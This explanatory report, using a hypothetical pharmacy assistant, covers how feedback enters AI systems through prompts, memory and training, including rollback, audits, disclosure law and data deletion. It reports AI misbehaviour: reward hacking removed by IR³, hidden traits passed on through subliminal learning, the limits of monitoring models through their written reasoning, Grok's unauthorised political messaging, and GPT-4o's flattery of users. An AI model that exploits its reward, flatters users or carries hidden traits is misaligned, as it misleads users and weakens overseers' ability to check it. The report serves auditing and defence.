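A model's written reasoning may offer another clue, though an unreliable one. Biddulph and Carroll point out that models sometimes answer without writing any reasoning, and that a quick decision about how to treat a user may never appear in it. A model also writes its reasoning only when it answers a question, so no one can read it in advance to learn what the model will do in a rare case. The problem may get worse with newer models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

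Once the auditors know what is wrong, the simplest remedy is to go back to the old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the training produced an adapter, the operator can just stop loading it. But a customer can't go back to a model that the provider has retired.

*IR³* (2026) tries to remove only the exploit and keep the improvements. It estimates the reward that a trained model seems to pursue and divides it into a legitimate part and an exploitative part. Developers can then train the model further in any of four ways:

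- They reward only the legitimate part, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to its current behaviour.
- They also subtract points for the exploitative part.
- They set a ceiling on the exploitative part and raise the penalty automatically whenever the model exceeds it.
- They generate varied answers and select those that score well on the legitimate part and low on the exploitative part.

All four methods depend on dividing the reward into the right parts. If sympathy and flattery end up in the same part, removing the flattery will also make the assistant less sympathetic. Each method also requires another round of training, which needs its own tests for side effects.

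### Traits that nobody can read in the data

Reading the feedback behind a weight update can fail to show developers what the update changed, even if they keep every example. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. For example, if researchers tell one model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a second model on those numbers, the second model may also favour cats.

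Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for a prompt that would explain such data. Write s* for the hidden system prompt and s for a candidate. For data that a model generated under s*, the average loss of the same model under s is

L(s) = H + KL(p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s))

where both terms are averages over the questions x. H measures the randomness of the original answers and does not depend on s. The KL divergence is zero when s = s*, and under mild conditions it is positive for every other prompt. So with unlimited data, the prompt that fits best is the one that produced it.

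Searching every possible prompt is impossible, so the SALVE method starts with a list of adjustable numbers in place of the system prompt. It tunes these numbers until the model predicts the data well, then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. SALVE builds the wording sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 64 continuations, measures how well each one predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

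SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. OPRO, an ordinary prompt optimiser that used GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts, never named it. In one run on the cat data, OPRO wrote instructions for a strict solver of number puzzles, as a person reading the data probably would have. GEPA-style optimisation can describe an exploit that is visible in answers and scores, but Hu and colleagues' result suggests that it could miss a trait that isn't visible there.

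The most relevant test for human feedback used real preference data. An earlier method selects existing pairs that agree strongly with a chosen prompt, so the selection can carry the trait even when every pair is a genuine human choice. SALVE reliably detected the prompt behind the selection. It was less reliable when the researchers had given the first model its trait by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. It also found traits in some data that had failed to change the second model, so a positive result is a reason to test the trained model but doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it.

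SALVE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the pharmacy could run it on an open-weight model but not on one it can only reach through a provider's service.

### The Grok prompt change

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process and broke its policies.

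xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that records every version of a file. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

If a prompt's history is public, anyone can compare two versions and see when a line was added. The May change would have been obvious to someone reading the prompt that Grok was actually using. But an unauthorised change may never reach the public copy, and readers can't verify that this copy matches the prompt in use. A change log also needn't show who asked for a line or what feedback led to it. xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change.

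A second failure showed that a published prompt can be incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Readers pointed to a line in the public prompt about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed it. A few days later, xAI blamed an update to other code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The company said it had found the harmful instructions by experimentally removing parts of the text. People outside the company could not run those experiments because they did not have the full prompt.

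The pharmacy should therefore save the complete prompt sent to the model, and have the program reject any system prompt without a recorded approval. It can also publish its own instructions, but customers' memories and messages must stay private, so outsiders will never have the complete prompt.

### What developers have to disclose

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, but other companies that build products on Claude can keep their prompts secret.

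Disclosure rules for training data are stricter than those for prompts. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template for this summary covers fine-tuning and alignment as well as initial training, and includes a question about whether the developer used people's interactions with its models. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a high-level summary of training datasets.

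These summaries give outsiders little help in tracing a behaviour to the feedback behind it. Neither law makes developers publish their preference pairs, the instructions they gave to judges, or how often the judges disagreed. But outsiders can examine individual disagreements in open datasets such as MultiPref, as *Diverging Preferences* did.

Some rules cover system prompts. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the system prompt to the EU's AI Office, in a report they don't have to publish in full. A July 2025 US executive order on federal purchases of language models lets vendors meet a transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents.

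A pharmacy in the EU that only writes a prompt does not become the developer of a general-purpose model. If it trains an existing model further, the Commission's guidelines suggest that it takes on a developer's duties only when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The training described in earlier sections would use far less than that.

### Deleting one person's feedback

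EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to require an organisation to erase their personal data. A comment such as "you forgot that I'm allergic to penicillin" is personal data if the pharmacy can link it to the customer who wrote it. Deleting the comment from the feedback database is only a start, because the pharmacy may have copied it or trained on it. Staff would have to check each place where it could have gone:

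1. They delete the comment, the stored conversation and any copies in test sets.
2. They look for the customer's words in the system prompt. A general rule about allergies can stay, since it contains nothing about this customer, but a worked example based on her message has to go.
3. They delete memory entries drawn from the conversation, along with any later entries that repeat them.
4. They remove her preference pairs from the training data, so that no future model learns from them.
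5. They decide whether existing reward models and trained weights still contain personal data.

Undoing what the feedback changed is the hardest step. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a developer processed the data unlawfully, regulators may in some cases order the developer to erase the model. A reward model trained on someone's choice between two replies is unlikely to reveal who made the choice, but a language model trained to imitate a customer's full message might repeat it.

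Large developers generally promise to keep deleted material out of future training. When Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 for permission to train on their chats, it said it would not use deleted conversations in later training, but that data it had already used would remain in the models trained on it. OpenAI has told ChatGPT users on its help pages that if they give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training.

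To remove a person's influence exactly, developers have to restore the weights from before training first used that person's data, then repeat the rest of the training without it. If they used a reward model trained on the same data, they have to retrain the reward model without it first. By the earlier estimate, repeating the whole run for the pharmacy would cost about $10,000 in computing.

The pharmacy could reduce the work by dividing customers into ten groups in advance, training a small reward model on each group's pairs and averaging the ten scores. One deletion would then require retraining only one of the ten models, but each model would have only a tenth of the data and may be less accurate. This helps only if the pharmacy uses the scores for best-of-n or for flagging replies, because a policy trained on the average would have learned from all ten groups.

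Testing the assistant's answers can't confirm that the deletion worked, because one pair among 10,000 usually changes the model less than retraining in a different random order would. An auditor has to rely on the training records, which should list the pairs used in each run.

Those records can contain personal data, so the pharmacy can't keep every comment forever to explain its prompt. When a customer asks for deletion, staff can replace her comment with a note that one supporting comment has been removed, and keep the test results that justify the line in the prompt.

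## Choosing a method and moving feedback between methods

A team with new feedback can decide where to put it by asking seven questions in order. The first ones are easy to answer and are often enough to decide. Training comes last because it takes the most resources and is the hardest to undo. This order is a rule of thumb and doesn't come from experiments.

1. Can someone state the wish as a rule? If two reviewers could read the rule and agree on whether a reply follows it, it belongs in the prompt. Otherwise, the team can start with worked examples or a rubric.
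2. Does it hold for one user or for all? One person's preference belongs in that person's memory.
3. How often will it change? Anything that may change before the next training run should stay as text.
4. How many questions will it affect? If only a few, a program can load the text when it is relevant. If most, the text belongs in the system prompt until the volume is high enough for training to be cheaper.
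5. Who can submit feedback? If outsiders can, staff should approve anything that will affect other users.
6. What must the team show an auditor? If it has to show the exact rule and the reason for it, the rule should stay as text or go into a program that enforces it.
7. Can the team train the weights at all? If not, it can still use best-of-n.

The pharmacy's three complaints lead to different answers:

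| Question | No question about allergies | Cold tone | Giving in about doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule? | Yes | Only in part | "Check the table first" is a rule, but following it takes skill |
| One user or all? | All | A shared minimum, with personal differences | All |
| How often will it change? | Rarely | Rarely | Doses change, but the need to check them doesn't |
| How many questions? | Those that lead to a recommendation | All | Few, but mistakes are dangerous |
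| Who submits feedback? | Customers and reviewers | Customers and reviewers, who may both favour agreeable replies | Customers who may be wrong, so a pharmacist should judge |
| What must an auditor see? | The line and its test results | The rubric | The dosage table and the pharmacist's checks |
| Can it train the weights? | No need | Only if examples fail | Only if the instruction fails |
| First choice | A line in the system prompt | Worked examples, then best-of-n with a rubric | The table and an instruction to check it |

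Tone is the hardest behavior to set for everyone. After OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it said no single default could suit every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. The pharmacy can require every reply to a worried customer to acknowledge the worry, and let the model adapt the rest of its tone to the preferences it has saved for each customer.

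### When two questions conflict

Suppose the assistant uses an outside program to check stock in most of its replies. Training is the better choice under question 4, because instructions for using the program take up space in nearly every prompt. But the supplier renames the program's commands twice a year, so text is better under question 3.

Ji, Huang and colleagues tested a similar case in *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about tables by calling software tools. With the tool names used in training, it answered 40.5% of questions correctly and got 96.5% of its calls right. When they renamed the tools, those figures fell to 16.5% and 54.0%. The model often used an old name even though the prompt gave the new one.

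In another version, they changed the tool names at random during training and penalised the model for using any name not in the current prompt. With renamed tools, the model then got 92.5% of its calls right and answered 32.4% of the questions correctly. The pharmacy can therefore train the model to check stock, if the volume justifies training, and keep the command names in the prompt.

### Comments into a rubric

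Reviewers can write the rubric by hand when it has four criteria for tone, but a program can write most of it when it has to draw on thousands of comments. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) started with clinicians' comments and star ratings on AI-written notes from about 22,000 medical visits.

1. A language model read the comments in batches and proposed yes-or-no questions, with "yes" meaning a good note.
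2. A program grouped similar questions, and a model merged each group into one.
3. A model removed questions that did not apply to every visit.
4. For each remaining question, a model rewrote ten passing notes so that they should fail. The researchers dropped the question if a judge model caught fewer than 70% of the failures.
5. A search chose a short set of questions that covered as many comments as possible with little overlap.

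This produced 25 questions, which the researchers compared with ten that a model had written without reading any comments. Across 109 pairs of notes, the notes that clinical experts preferred scored significantly higher on the longer checklist but not on the shorter one. The longer checklist's advantage may come partly from its length, since 25 questions can distinguish notes more finely than ten. The ten questions touched on 97.8% of the comments, compared with 98.8% for the 25, so reading the comments added few new topics.

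The fourth step is useful even for a short rubric. The pharmacy can take ten warm replies, remove the sentence in each that acknowledges the customer's situation, and keep that criterion only if the judge detects the omission in at least seven of them.

### Principles into preference pairs

Written principles can also replace the people who compare answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful without collecting human judgements of harm. Their constitution was a list of 16 principles, one of which was for the judge to prefer what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.

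A model first answered harmful requests. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. That model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose the better one under a random principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

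The labels were probabilities, so if the judge gave answer A a 70% chance of being better, the reward model learned to predict 70%. When the judge reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. Keeping the labels between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the target score difference from ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

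Human judges found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. But the comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the judges were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the people who supplied the older labels had often rewarded evasion.

Too much training also led the assistant to add reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies. Rewriting the principles seemed to help, and the researchers could produce new labels without hiring anyone. If the pharmacy trained for warmth this way, it should watch for the same problem.

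### A long prompt into weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a given text as it behaves with it. In the older form, a model with the text in its prompt writes answers, and the model in training imitates them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, instead have the model in training write the answers, so that it learns from its own mistakes:

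1. The student, which does not receive the text, answers a question.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model with the text in its prompt, reads that answer and computes its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Write c for the text and y_<t for the tokens before position t. Training lowers the average, over all positions, of

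KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t))

Suppose that at one position the reply can start either a question about allergies or a recommendation. The teacher, with the allergy rule in its prompt, gives the question a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.3. The divergence is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.03 nats. It falls to 0.04 nats when the student's probability reaches 0.8. Nobody has to label the replies, because the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

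Ye and colleagues tested this with a system prompt for multiple-choice medical questions. They trained for 50 steps of 128 questions each, or 6,400 answers in total.

| Model | No prompt | Prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

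The trained models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar result on mathematics and games to the extra practice that training provides, so some of the gain here may come from practising medical questions rather than from absorbing the prompt. In a separate test, they trained a prompt for detecting harmful content into a small model. The model's medical accuracy stayed close to its starting level, while the older method left it about 4 points lower.

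Leaving the old text in the prompt after training can make a model less accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that restoring the text lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 settings, where the model got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on medical questions fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, although the same prompt had helped the model before training.

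Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with a second penalty, which keeps the answers the student gives with the text close to those it gives without it. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of correct answers that the text overturned fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. The penalty reduced this share in 12 of the 14 settings. But in one game where the text was still useful after training, the penalty lowered the success rate with the text from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. After distilling a prompt, the pharmacy should remove the old text and test the assistant both with and without it, in case someone later puts it back.

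### Online Experiential Learning

Distillation can also be part of a loop in which a model keeps learning from its own work. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, tried this with two text games on small grids. The model got no explanation of the rules, but after each move it received a description of what had happened, such as the player hitting a wall.

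1. The model plays, and a program saves the moves and the game's messages.
2. The model reads the saved games one at a time and writes general lessons, adding each new lesson to the earlier ones. It repeats this ten times with different random choices, which gives ten sets of lessons.
3. A program takes other saved games and cuts each one off just before a move.
4. The student chooses the next move without the lessons. A frozen copy of the model, with one set of lessons in its prompt, supplies the probabilities for distillation.
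5. The trained model goes back to playing, and the cycle starts again.

Training uses no scores or human labels. It also doesn't need access to the game, because the student continues saved games one move at a time.

| What the model learned from | Game | Before | Text in the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records of its games | Sokoban | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Its own lessons | Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
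| Its own lessons | Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| A larger model's lessons | Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |

These are success rates after one round. Turning the records into lessons mattered a lot, since training on the raw records achieved almost nothing. The larger model's lessons helped less than the small model's own, perhaps because they described strategies the small model could not carry out. Success rose again in later rounds, and by the third round, replies in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. The model's ability to follow unrelated instructions hardly changed.

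A shop assistant gets much less reliable feedback than a player in these games. A game is always right when it reports that a move hit a wall, but a customer who disputes a dose may be wrong. The pharmacy should have staff read the lessons between steps 2 and 3, while a false lesson is still easy to delete. Dong and colleagues had no such review and did not test lessons drawn from people's comments.

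### Which lessons to keep as text

Ji and colleagues built the distinction between lasting and changing knowledge into a system called COVE. When COVE saves a lesson, a model labels it volatile, stable or strategic. Volatile lessons, such as tool names, always stay as text. Stable lessons, such as a reliable method of proof, can go into the weights. Strategic lessons, such as a plan for finding errors, stay as text until they have repeatedly proved reliable. If the system keeps having to correct a lesson, it relabels the lesson as volatile.

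COVE starts training when stored text stops improving results, when it has enough good attempts to learn from, or when the model fails so often at first that it can't produce useful lessons. After training, COVE tests the model on held-out tasks with and without each stable lesson. If a lesson that used to help no longer makes a difference, COVE stops loading it but can archive it for auditors.

| Task | Text only | Training only | COVE |
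|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 3.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Programming | 31.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Questions about tables | 53.5% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 66.2% | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Mathematics | 84.0% | 91.6% | 91.7% |

Choosing where to store each lesson barely improved accuracy over training on everything, except on questions about tables, where keeping everything as text did best. The main benefit was that COVE used 86% fewer training tokens. Stored text was not enough for the proofs. The untrained model solved none of them, and giving it more lessons did not reduce its errors.

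At the pharmacy, a lesson such as "If a customer asks again, explain it differently" would be strategic, and reviewers should watch how it works before anyone trains the model to follow it.

### What each move costs

| Move | Cost | What an auditor gains | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments into a rubric | A model can check every reply, but each criterion adds to the price | A short list instead of thousands of comments | Rare complaints that no criterion covers |
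| Principles into preference pairs | About $20 for a model to label 10,000 pairs, compared with $50,000 for people | A stated aim for the labels | A human choice behind each label |
| Prompt or memory into weights | Fewer tokens per question, but new training for each new model | A record of the aim, if the team keeps the text | The ability to edit or delete one line |

The $20 figure is based on the judge reading 1,000 tokens per pair at the pharmacy's input price. Distillation also avoids the cost of labels. If the computing for distillation cost $10,000, as in the earlier estimate for RLHF, removing 1,500 tokens from the prompt would save that much after 3.3 million questions, or almost three years.

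### A release routine

Even a single prompt line needs thorough testing. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten its answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, and that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests, run while the company was investigating complaints, showed a 3% drop in quality on two models.

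Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It said its own use of the product and its evaluations had not at first reproduced the problems users reported. Two other changes had also caused faults at different times and for different users, which made the causes harder to separate. OpenAI had begun withdrawing its GPT-4o update, which changed the weights, three days after release. Users had the faulty line for about as long as the faulty weights, even though deleting a line takes only a moment.

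The pharmacy can use the same routine for prompts, memories and weights:

1. Run the old and new versions on held-out questions, with the settings that customers get.
2. Run a test for each past complaint. If there are 40 tests and each has a 2% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one will fail in 55% of releases. Staff should therefore repeat a failed test before they block a release, but a wrong dose should block it at once.
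3. Try one change at a time on 5% of customers. A pharmacist then reads 300 of their conversations about doses. If none contains a serious mistake, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a fault that common would escape 300 checks only 5% of the time.
4. Write down the conditions for rollback before the trial, and name someone who can order it. For example, the pharmacy could go back if a pharmacist confirms a wrong dose, or if the share of recommendations preceded by a question about allergies falls below 80%.
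5. Give every stored instruction an owner and a review date. Opening hours might need a review every three months and the allergy rule every year, and all instructions need one when the model changes.

Staff should save the prompt, the memory and the weights together as one version. Suppose the pharmacy trains the allergy rule into the weights, deletes it from the prompt and later restores the old weights without the old prompt. The assistant would then have neither the instruction nor the trained behavior.

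If an instruction no longer affects the relevant test results when it comes up for review, staff can remove it from the prompt and archive it with the comments and test results that led to it.
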